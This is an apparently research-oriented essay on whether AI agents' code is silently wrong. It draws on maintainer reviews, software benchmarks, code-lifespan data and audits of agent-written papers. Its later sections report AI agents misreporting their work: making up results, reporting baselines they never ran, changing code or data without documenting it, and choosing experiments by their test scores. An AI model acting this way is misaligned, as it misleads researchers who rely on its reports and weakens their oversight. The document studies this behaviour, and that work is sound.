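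If the silent-error view is right, coding uplift should keep rising while researcher uplift lags well behind, and researchers should spend a growing share of their time checking results. Forecasts based on automatically scored tasks should be most misleading for new experiments, where nobody knows the right answer. They should be more accurate for work like making an existing training loop faster, because researchers can compare the new loop's output with the old one's. Agents should speed up debugging most when it starts from an error message.

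The view would be hard to defend if teams that independently repeated agents' experiments almost always reached the same conclusions, or if a few minutes of checking by people or other agents caught nearly all the errors that mattered.

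## What the gap between passing tests and acceptable code consists of

A maintainer may reject code that passed its tests because it lacks a description or because it gives a wrong answer. People who argue that quality matters little in short-lived code can dismiss the first objection but not the second. METR has twice had people review agents' submissions and record the problems they found, the first time on a very small scale.

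### Fifteen submissions from 2025

For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR gave an agent 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a testing library for Python. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year. The tasks came from projects also used in the trial of developer productivity, and had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent never saw the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and it passed them in 38% of its runs.

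METR's staff then read 15 submissions, each for a different task, and judged none of them mergeable. Only four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4 submissions) | Failed the tests (11 submissions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core functionality wrong or missing | 1 of 4 | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 of 4 | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 of 4 | 89% |
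| Formatting, style-checker or type problems | 3 of 4 | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or wordy code | 2 of 4 | 64% |

One submission passed every test and still did the wrong thing. One case out of four is weak evidence of how common this is, with an exact 95% confidence interval from under 1% to 81%. The other faults were much more common. Every submission had at least three of the five, so even the ones that worked needed several repairs before they could be accepted.

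The two views would treat missing tests, the most frequent fault, differently. Daniels counts unit tests among the habits that a researcher can often skip. On the silent-error view, a missing test doesn't make a result wrong, but it removes one chance to catch an error.

The 26 minutes in the earlier cleanup example came from these four passing submissions. METR estimated that each of them needed at least 15 minutes of human work, and that all 15 submissions needed an average of 42 minutes. The 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours the maintainers had needed on average to do a task from scratch. The people who made these estimates were not the projects' own developers. The estimates also include writing the missing tests and, in one case, fixing wrong behavior, so tidying a script would probably take less time.

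METR printed one agent's submission next to the human solution. The task was to cut a piece out of a string by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one character. If someone asks for characters 0 to 10 of "hello", the human's function first lowers the 10 to 5. The agent's function skips this step and looks up the tenth entry in a list of four, which gives JavaScript's `undefined`. It then passes that to a built-in function that treats a missing end point as the end of the string. This correctly returns "hello", but it relies on a quirk of the language that isn't noted in the code. A maintainer has good reason to object, because a later change could easily break the function, but someone who needs it for one afternoon has much less reason to.

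### What maintainers objected to in 2026

In the second study, by METR (2026), four active maintainers, who decide what gets merged, reviewed the code instead of METR's staff. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one was from pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 agent submissions for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tasks people have checked. The submissions came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

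The benchmark's automated grader runs two sets of tests. OpenAI explains that one set fails before the human fix and passes after it, while the other passes before and after, so it catches damage to the rest of the project. The main analysis covers submissions that passed both sets and counts the rest as rejected.

Maintainers can be strict about human code too, so METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers, who weren't told which patches were human-written, accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it.

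These figures are enough to work out the averages behind them. If the grader passes A% of submissions and maintainers accept M%, then

A − M = 34.9 and A − M / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives M ≈ 23 and A ≈ 58. Out of 100 submissions, then, about 58 passed the tests, and maintainers accepted 23 of those and rejected 35. They rejected about 60% of the agents' passing code, compared with 32% of the human patches.

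For each rejection, the maintainers chose one of three main reasons: core functional failure (the code has bugs or doesn't resolve the reported problem), damage to other code, or poor code quality, such as wordiness or a breach of the project's standards. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. An engineer quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) said that damage to other code was rarely the reason.

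The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more cases where its code passed the tests but didn't work. With Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable code barely rose, though many submissions moved from failing the tests to falling short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

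An acceptance rate does not show this kind of progress. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* fitted several curves to METR's acceptance rates, found that a flat line predicted them best, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. The data cover five models, which is too few to support that conclusion. It also requires treating a program that gives wrong answers as no worse than one that is only untidy, a difference that would matter a great deal to a researcher running a one-off experiment.

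The time horizons that METR computed from the same reviews have the same problem. The automated grader gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a horizon of 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of 39 minutes, but both had a horizon of 2 minutes when judged by what maintainers would merge. The two models are very unlikely to be equally useful for throwaway scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes according to the grader and 8 minutes by the maintainers' standard. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but it is confident that the grader overstates the horizon by a lot.

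### How much of the gap is functional

If reviewers could reject code only for functional reasons, some of the 35 rejections would become acceptances and the gap would shrink. "Functional" here includes core failures and damage to other code. METR presents the mix of reasons in a chart and describes it in general terms, so the table below uses three possible values for the functional share.

The answer also depends on why maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches. The middle column assumes functional reasons were as common in those rejections as in rejections of agent patches. The last column assumes none of the human patches had a functional fault. Percentages in brackets are shares of the original 24.2 points.

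| Share of rejections with a functional reason | Gap left if human patches had the same mix | Gap left if human patches had no functional faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.7 points (7%) | 3.5 points (14%) |
| 25% | 4.5 points (18%) | 8.7 points (36%) |
| 50% | 9.8 points (40%) | 17.5 points (72%) |

The last column is probably closer to the truth, since the projects had already merged the human patches and people were using them. Then, even if only a quarter of the rejections were for functional faults, about a third of the gap would remain. A forecaster would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to style, but more wrong to treat every rejected submission as useless.

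The calculation relies on the main reasons maintainers gave for rejecting patches, but a reviewer who sees a badly organized patch may reject it for that and never reach the bug. The 2025 study, which recorded every fault it found, shows how often faults occur together. The reviewers in 2026 also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, so they may have missed bugs that appear only when the code runs.

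*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, covers 480 changes that maintainers rejected, mostly without giving a reason. Where they gave one, 8% of the rejections cited incorrect or broken behavior, 6% a design they didn't want and 6% doubts about the speed gain. The researchers sampled 30 of the rejected changes and managed to run 23, six of which made the program slower. One, in the scheduling software cal.com, was 25% slower and returned only half the available time slots for one time zone. The stated reasons don't show how many maintainers had noticed such problems.

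In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers' stated reasons for rejecting agents' code had more to do with its behavior than its style. They cited style or formatting in 3.7% of rejections and missing or failing tests in 4.1%. They cited new bugs or broken interfaces in 10.7% of rejections for the coding agent Copilot and 46.7% for another agent, Cursor. Security fixes are unusual changes, though, and here, too, many rejections came without an explanation. Style problems often don't prevent a merge. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of agents' proposals to reorganize code, and that many of the merged proposals introduced new warnings from a style checker.

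Both METR studies also gave the agent a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could probably remove many of the quality problems. A project can write its conventions into the agent's instructions once, but someone has to notice a bug before asking for a fix. A round of revision might well remove more style problems than functional ones.

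### Newer models

The closest follow-ups with newer models are benchmarks that score code against maintainers' standards. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write tasks and mark some of each task's requirements as "blockers". A submission that misses a blocker scores zero, while problems with readability or style usually only lower the score. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

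Some blockers concern correct behavior, but others concern only the design. In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through that function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The submission failed, though the same code would have been fine in an experiment script.

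The second version of the benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), adds "thoroughness" criteria, which check things that the instructions imply but don't state. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, the agent should fix both. A fix that misses the second bug seems to do what the user asked, but the code still misbehaves. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

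The same two models scored higher in a comparison that appears to be independent. On the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Some of the requirements again represent problems that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full marks in all five of its attempts. Both benchmarks are weighted toward difficult tasks, so their scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary work, and a total score doesn't separate wrong behavior from poor design.

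*Needle in the Repo* (2026) does separate them. Its tasks have a shortcut that passes the hidden tests but breaks a structural requirement, such as keeping one part of a program from depending on another. Many systems took the shortcut. Success rates ranged from 4.3% to 58.7% depending on the type of requirement, which suggests that poor quality in agents' code comes more from a few specific design weaknesses than from general sloppiness. But the tasks were built to elicit this kind of failure, so they can't show how common it is.

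### From library patches to experiments

Even exact percentages for METR's three reasons would not apply to research code, because the projects in both studies have unusually good tests. The 2025 study used only tasks for which a maintainer had written tests, and people had screened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Experiment code often has no tests. In the 2025 sample, 4 of the 15 submissions passed the tests, and one of those 4 had wrong core functionality. Without the tests, a researcher would have received all 15, including 12 with wrong core functionality. The researcher would have noticed any of the 12 that crashed or produced obvious nonsense, but the rest would have been silent errors.

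The maintainers of a library have to consider every input a user might supply, while a researcher only needs the code to work on one set of data. A scheduling function that loses half the slots in one time zone is a serious bug in cal.com but harmless in an analysis that never uses that time zone. Some of the functional errors that lead maintainers to reject code would therefore not matter in an experiment.

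Some quality problems would matter more. *Needle in the Repo* looks for, among other faults, randomness fixed inside a program's main logic, where a test can't control it. This is a maintenance problem in ordinary software, but in an experiment it could keep the researcher from repeating the run with different random seeds to learn whether an improvement is larger than the usual variation between runs.

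The maintainers could also compare the code with a description of what it should do, such as the bug report for a fix to pytest. An experiment with a weak baseline could pass every check on METR's list.

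## How long research code lasts, and what poor quality costs later work

People who would leave experiment code untidy claim that researchers soon discard most of it and that untidiness causes few problems in the code they keep. The evidence on the first claim is indirect, because no AI developer seems to have published how much of its research code it discards and how much becomes shared infrastructure. Benchmarks in which agents have to build on code that agents wrote provide better evidence on the second.

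### How much code researchers throw away

The closest thing to a figure for an AI developer comes from a dispute over how much code AI writes. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research checked the prediction in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counts all useful code, including scripts that people ran once.

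These two shares give a rough idea of how much useful code never gets merged. Let x be the unmerged part of all useful code. If AI wrote every line of that part, its share of all useful code is

0.5 × (1 − x) + x = 0.5 + 0.5x

This share is closer to 90% than to 50% only if it is above 70%, which requires x to be above 40%. If the share is 90%, x is 80%. If people wrote some of the unmerged code, x is larger still. These figures depend on Greenblatt's guesses, and he warns that the wider share is hard to measure. The wider share also covers both product and research code, and a researcher may use a script for a year without merging it.

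One of the 53 engineers and researchers Anthropic interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) described some research code as disposable. They said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude", but that design problems and conceptually difficult work did not.

*FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (Hasselbring, Carr and colleagues, 2019) measured the time between the first and last recorded change in repositories connected to research papers. The median was eight months for 2,872 repositories mentioned in preprints, mainly on AI topics. It was 15 days for repositories in computational science and five years for those cited in a large computer science library.

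Eight months is close to Daniels's estimate that research projects last weeks to months, but the figure could be too high or too low. Three quarters of the repositories in the AI-heavy group had changed within the past year, so many of them were still in development. Other repositories look short-lived only because researchers uploaded finished code along with the paper, which is why one genetics repository has a lifespan of one day. Unpublished scripts don't appear in the data.

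Researchers often stop updating code they publish for others, even when people still want to use it. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) followed 27 repositories, and by January 2026, developers had not changed 22 of them for at least 180 days. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found that many research repositories had no updates after publication, often despite requests from users.

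A few research programs last much longer. Hasselbring and colleagues mention Caffe, a deep-learning framework that began as research software and five years later had many users and commercial offshoots. OpenAI has also described prototypes that became shared scientific software.

Code in maintained software lasts for years. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studied 120 TypeScript projects and found that half of all lines were deleted within 3.0 years. Gurov's models could barely predict which lines of a project would be deleted early. Given two lines from the same project, they ranked them correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher knows more about a new script than those models did, but the result is a reason to doubt confident predictions on the first day that a script won't last.

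Agents could shorten these lifespans by making code cheap to replace, but merged code shows no sign of this so far. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed about 649,000 lines in 215 open-source repositories until the end of 2025. Agents' lines were not modified any sooner than human lines, and when every pull request was given equal weight, they were modified at 0.83 times the human rate. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that this lower rate held only under that weighting and only for agents that people supervised.

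### What a lab would have to measure

An AI company could measure how long its research code lasts from its own records, but the result would depend heavily on how it counted. It would have to follow files from their creation, because a count that starts when code is merged leaves out most throwaway scripts. It would also have to decide whether code that moves still counts as the same code. In Gurov's data, the median life of a line falls from 3.0 years to 1.3 if moved and rewritten lines count as dead. The same problem would arise in a lab where agents copy useful pieces from colleagues' experiments, since parts of a deleted script may remain in other scripts.

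The measured share of code that later changes also depends on whether one counts lines or pull requests. Rahman and colleagues imagine 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody changes those. In this example 91% of the lines have changed, but they all come from 1% of the pull requests.

Besides a good survival curve, the company would need to know how often people change the surviving code and how many results depend on it. For example, an evaluation program might make up 1% of a lab's code but produce most of its published numbers.

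### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages. In one, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add support for JavaScript and C++, then more powerful searches and automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designed its first version around Python has a lot to rewrite. Agents start each stage with their own earlier code but no memory of the earlier conversation, and they never see the tests.

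The benchmark measures how far complexity piles up in a few big functions, which Orlanski and colleagues call structural erosion. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so it grows with every added branch. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with complexity 20 has a mass of 200. Ten 25-line functions with complexity 4 have a mass of 20 each, or 200 in total. A program with these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

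Averages across the tested agents got worse as the problems went on:

| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions that pass the core tests | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Functions with complexity of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |
| Cost per stage, relative to the start | 1 | 2.2 |

Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and none of the 15 models solved every stage of any problem. On average, agents' code was twice as eroded as the code in 473 human Python repositories.

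Newer models have not done much better. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, with code that passes every test, including those from earlier stages, in 16.3% of stages. The best model in the original study, GPT-5.5, reached 14.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 14.3%. Erosion in the late-2026 models' code ranges from 0.47 to 0.79, still above the human average of 0.34.

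It is tempting to conclude that the mess caused the failures, but later stages also ask for more, and nobody ran them from clean code for comparison. One of the benchmark's own experiments points the other way. When the instructions listed sloppy habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it fully solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If messy structure were the main obstacle, tidier code should have helped. (The extra instructions may have distracted the model from the task, so this isn't conclusive.)

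### Messy code and broken code

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents work through 98 development goals from seven open-source projects, starting either from the developers' code or from whatever the agents had built so far. Agents scored above 80% when they started from the developers' code and at most 38% when they built on their own code. They kept adding new features successfully, but they also kept breaking old ones, and these faults accumulated.

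This comparison can't separate code that is hard to extend from code that is already broken. Pan, Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026). They took 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

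Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. If the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points, and it depended almost entirely on whether the inherited code already failed some of those tests:

| Agent's starting code | Share of pairs | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from agent's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
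| Fails earlier tests | 68% | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 32% | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row exists by definition, because inherited failures count against the agent. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often when they started from broken code, and 1.4 points less often when they started from code that passed, a difference that could be chance. Weighted by their share of the pairs, the broken starting points account for about 5.1 points of the overall 5.6-point drop.

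One agent, asked to let a program read its input from a string, split the string into lines and lost the line endings. On the next task, it read its own faulty code and copied the mistake into a second function. The same agent solved this second task when it started from the developers' version of the code.

Code that passes its tests can still cause failures later. In another project, an agent had to make a scheduling module work with Python 3. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole module, but the agent repaired only the places that the task used. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next, then failed 8 of 10 tests after the project added code that relied on those names. Such maintainability problems are real, but they were too rare, or too often offset by cases where the agent's code helped, to show up in the average. When agents succeeded from both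 starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code than on the developers' code. This suggests that d in the p × n × d rule is small when an agent makes the next change.

The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three tasks may be too few for untidiness to build up. Pan and colleagues also didn't test people, who may find messy code harder to work with than agents do.

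### Months of work on low-quality code

Greenblatt has tried much longer projects. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, early 2026; SWE means software engineering), he described two that he estimated would take 3 to 30 person-years. Agents working almost autonomously completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features.

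The code quality was low, and Greenblatt had to remind the agents to clean up even though his instructions told them to. He has since found methods he thinks would have made the code mostly acceptable. The agents still made progress because they could write tests, run them and keep fixing whatever failed, so bad decisions rarely stopped them. In *SlopCodeBench* and in Pan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the tests used for scoring were hidden, and agents often built on code without knowing it had failed.

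So agents can do months' worth of work on top of poor code, at least when the result is easy to check. We don't know how much further they would have got with better code, since Greenblatt had no cleaner version to compare. He says most AI research is harder to check, because it needs expensive experiments or judgment about what the results mean. On a hard AI research task, his agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a bit over a week. He blamed this limited progress on poor ideas and poor use of time, not messy code.

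### Anthropic's view of Claude's code

Code quality would be a much smaller concern if agents wrote code as maintainable as people's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses data up to May 2026, reports that they now roughly do. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, believe that Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and is about equal now. Anthropic expects it to be better within the year. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

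This is a developer's opinion of its own product, based on staff impressions rather than a blind comparison like the one METR ran with maintainers. In the company's 2025 survey, which covers the period before parity, some staff reported spending more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to debug and clean up its code. About 8.6% of the tasks people gave Claude's coding tool were small improvements, such as reorganizing code to make it easier to maintain. This doesn't show that researchers spent a large part of their week cleaning up agents' code, because the figure is a share of tasks rather than working hours, and humans probably wrote some of the code that needed improving.

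Making Claude's code as maintainable as human code would also not reduce silent errors. Anthropic says the evidence that Claude's code works is clear, and cites a rising rate of successful sessions, which reached 76% on the most open-ended tasks. But another copy of Claude decides whether a session succeeded, partly by whether the user had to correct anything. If neither the user nor that copy notices that a script loaded the wrong dataset, the session can count as a success.

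### Where the premise holds

One-off analyses, debugging scripts and failed experiments are the research code most likely to be short-lived. They probably make up a large part of a lab's code, though nobody has measured how much, and their untidiness harms almost no one.

Putting off cleaning the code is less safe for an experiment that works than for one that fails. The author can still wait until colleagues reuse the code, as long as someone then checks what it does as well as how it is written.

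People write training loops, data pipelines and evaluation programs to last, so the premise that research code is short-lived is false for them. Untidy code may still hinder agents little if good tests protect what already works. Without such tests, an agent can carry an old mistake into new code, as the agent that lost the line endings did.

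## How often research code written by AI agents is silently wrong

Pan and colleagues could count agents' broken code because the projects they used had tests. New experiments rarely have tests, so anyone who wants an error rate for research code has to read the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research on their own, points out that success on software benchmarks doesn't show that an agent's research code is correct, because code can run without computing what the agent's paper describes.

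Several groups have therefore compared papers written by agents with the code, logs and output behind them. They count mismatches, which can come from misreporting as well as from faulty code. Suppose an agent's paper gives a model's accuracy over all questions as 0.75. If the script printed 0.45, the code was right and the agent misreported the result. If the script printed 0.75 because it dropped the blank answers, as `f` did, the code was wrong and the agent reported its output accurately. The silent-error view is mainly about faulty code. An invented number can mislead a researcher just as badly, but it isn't evidence that agents make coding mistakes.

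### Papers that don't match their code

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, choosing the questions and running the experiments itself. The agents had only short guidelines, including a rule that every number in a paper must match the experimental results exactly. Two of the researchers examined each paper together with its code and output.

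| Agent and model | Paper doesn't match code or results | Experiments too limited | Work departs from the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex (OpenAI), GPT-5.4 | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic), Opus 4.6 | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (Moonshot AI), K2.5 | 77% | 82% | 33% |

Each agent wrote 39 papers, so the mismatches affected 2, 12 and 30 papers. These counts differ so much that an average over the three agents would mean little. The agents also had different weaknesses. Codex rarely misreported anything, but it often ran small experiments and presented them as pilot studies. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on its papers, about four hours each compared with 13 for Claude Code.

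The mismatches include numbers that differ from the code's output, settings that differ from those stated in the paper, and methods that are missing from the code. Many were not honest coding mistakes, since Kimi Code made up results and reported baselines it had never run, and Claude Code occasionally made up results after an experiment failed. So the 31% and 77% are too high as estimates of how often these agents' papers contained a visible coding error. They could still be too low as estimates of how often the papers contained any coding error, because an auditor who compares a paper with its code can miss a mistake that appears in both.

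The papers alone gave little sign of these problems. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading AI conference.

### Results that reproduce anyway

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) audited the output of AutoSOTA, an automated system that searches for improvements to AI models. AutoSOTA's developers had released 188 repositories, each with a report written by agents. Shen and colleagues excluded 92 that they couldn't verify, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. For the other 96, three Claude models looked for inconsistencies between report and code. Three of the researchers then checked every problem the models raised and inspected the repositories in which the models had found none.

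The study found at least one inconsistency in 28 of the 96 repositories it included, or 29%. The rate for all 188 could be anywhere from 15%, if all 92 excluded repositories were consistent, to 64%, if none were.

In ten cases, the most common problem, the code implemented a substantially different method from the one in the report. In seven cases, test data or answers had leaked into training or tuning. Settings differed from the stated ones in four cases, and a method was missing from the code in another four. Only one repository had results typed directly into the code, and none had a fabricated dataset.

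Wrong methods and leakage are the problems most like the silent errors described earlier. Since the audit found 33 cases of all kinds in 28 repositories, these two problems must have affected between 12 and 17 repositories, or about 13% to 18% of the 96. Some of these cases may be deliberate changes, since Shen and colleagues suspect that agents tend to alter the code to improve performance and then fail to document it.

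In one repository, the agent estimated how a treatment's effect varies from person to person. It reported cutting the error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 by giving the model each person's estimated chance of receiving the treatment and combining several models. But the code used a different technique, based on a single model of treated and untreated people. The improvement may be real, but a researcher who read the report might build the next experiment on a method the agent never ran.

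Shen and colleagues also had agents rerun the experiments, and examined the records of those runs by hand. In 33 repositories, the reported numbers came out again:

| | Code matches the report | Code doesn't match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported numbers reproduced | 25 | 8 |
| Reported numbers not reproduced | 43 | 20 |

Rerunning the code is the obvious way to check a result, but it would not have exposed the eight repositories in the top right. A rerun can reveal that an agent made up a number or got lucky with a random seed, but it repeats any mistake in the code itself. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the second run trains on the same questions and gets the same inflated score. Likewise, the faulty `mean_loss` function prints 3.0 every time it runs.

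Reproducible numbers were only weak evidence that the code was right. The code disagreed with the report in 24% of the repositories whose numbers could be reproduced and in 32% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Failure to reproduce was also weak evidence of an error. In one case, an agent's pipeline couldn't run because the file meant to hold the trained model contained a web page.

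### Shortcuts that never reached the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two older open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and found several wrong results that came from neither bugs nor invented numbers. The paper used a made-up task, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule about sequences of colored shapes, so that neither system could have seen it before.

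To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test data. They found no case of this in 20 runs of each system.

But Agent Laboratory used only part of the supplied data or generated new data in two runs, and The AI Scientist v2 did so in five. In three of these runs, the reported accuracy was 100%. Agent Laboratory recorded in its logs that it made the change to speed up training or prototyping, but didn't mention the change in its papers. The AI Scientist v2 also left it out of some of its papers. The programs did achieve these scores, but on different data from what the researcher had supplied. For the researcher, the effect is the same as when a script loads the old mix of data by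 mistake.

The systems also had to choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked the more flattering one. The order in which the instructions listed the measures influenced Agent Laboratory's choice. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 40% of its runs and instead used others, such as training loss.

Selective reporting was a larger problem. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between versions of a model and save the test data for a final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and recorded which one it chose. They then reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the candidate with the worst validation results, but after the reversal it chose that one 49% of the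 time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Choosing the version with the highest test score makes results look better than they are. If five versions are equally good and their test scores vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest score will on average be about 1.2 points too high. The reported improvement could therefore be pure luck even if every script were free of bugs. This problem arose because the systems were designed to give the selection step access to the test scores, and developers can remove that access.

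### Where in an experiment the errors arise

Two benchmarks divide failures by stage, though both tested models from 2025 or earlier. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks drawn from 51 published AI papers. Agents received a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, compared their designs, code and conclusions with the originals, and the researchers ran part of the code.

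The most common failure was leaving out an essential part of the implementation (39.7%). Some agents omitted techniques that the method called for, such as blending training images. Training runs without an error when this step is missing, so a researcher who assumes it is there gets no warning. Problems with the software environment (29.4%) and with scripts or files (23.8%) were also common, but many of these stop the program with an error.

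Kon and colleagues also found that code written by the agent OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 33.2% of the time, and both ran and suited the task 14.9% of the time, so more than half of the code that ran did not suit the task. With o3-mini, the figures were 15.0% and 2.9%. These models are far behind current ones, and the judge may have rejected some valid alternatives to the original code.

The failures may have become less obvious since then. *VeriLoop* (2026), which describes a checking system for research agents, reports that agents now rarely fail by omitting files and instead produce code that runs cleanly but contains subtle bugs or leads to unsupported claims. Seven of the 16 projects used to test the system were defective, but 16 is too few to show how common defects are in ordinary use.

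Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *FIRE-Bench* that most of the agents' wrong or missing conclusions came from planning the experiment or interpreting its results, rather than from coding. They asked agents to rediscover findings from 30 published studies of language models, without showing them the original experiments. An AI model traced each error to a stage of the work, and the researchers reviewed its judgments.

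One task was to find out whether a language model predicts higher medical costs for patients of certain races. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added one label at a time and compared the predictions. Wang and colleagues report that agents added the labels without first removing the other clues to race. Such code can do exactly what the agent planned and still give a misleading answer. This is a silent error in the broad sense, like a weak baseline, but more careful programming would not fix it.

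Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did best, and about 52% of its claims matched the published findings. Of the rest, 65.5% contradicted those findings, or roughly 31% of all its claims. For Codex with GPT-5, about 39% of all claims contradicted the findings. These figures include wrong conclusions from any cause, not only faulty code.

Wang and colleagues also added ten tasks from other research areas. On the ones that needed more computing, the main problems shifted from planning to implementation and execution. This matters for AI companies, whose experiments are often much larger than those in the main benchmark.

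### Two projects in which the engineering worked

The strongest evidence against the silent-error view comes from a study of much longer projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing credits. The two papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

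The agents reviewed the literature, debugged rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, but they didn't have to help with the research code. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Kirgis and colleagues read all the agents' committed code and the raw records of their model calls, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents, to which the main agent delegates work, made up or misreported results five times. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five cases.

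The agents also corrected subtler mistakes. In one project, the agent repeated the experiment on a second model and the result seemed to reverse the main finding, until it checked the statistics and found an error. In the other, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and this fairer comparison overturned its main claim. Both problems could have reached a paper unnoticed.

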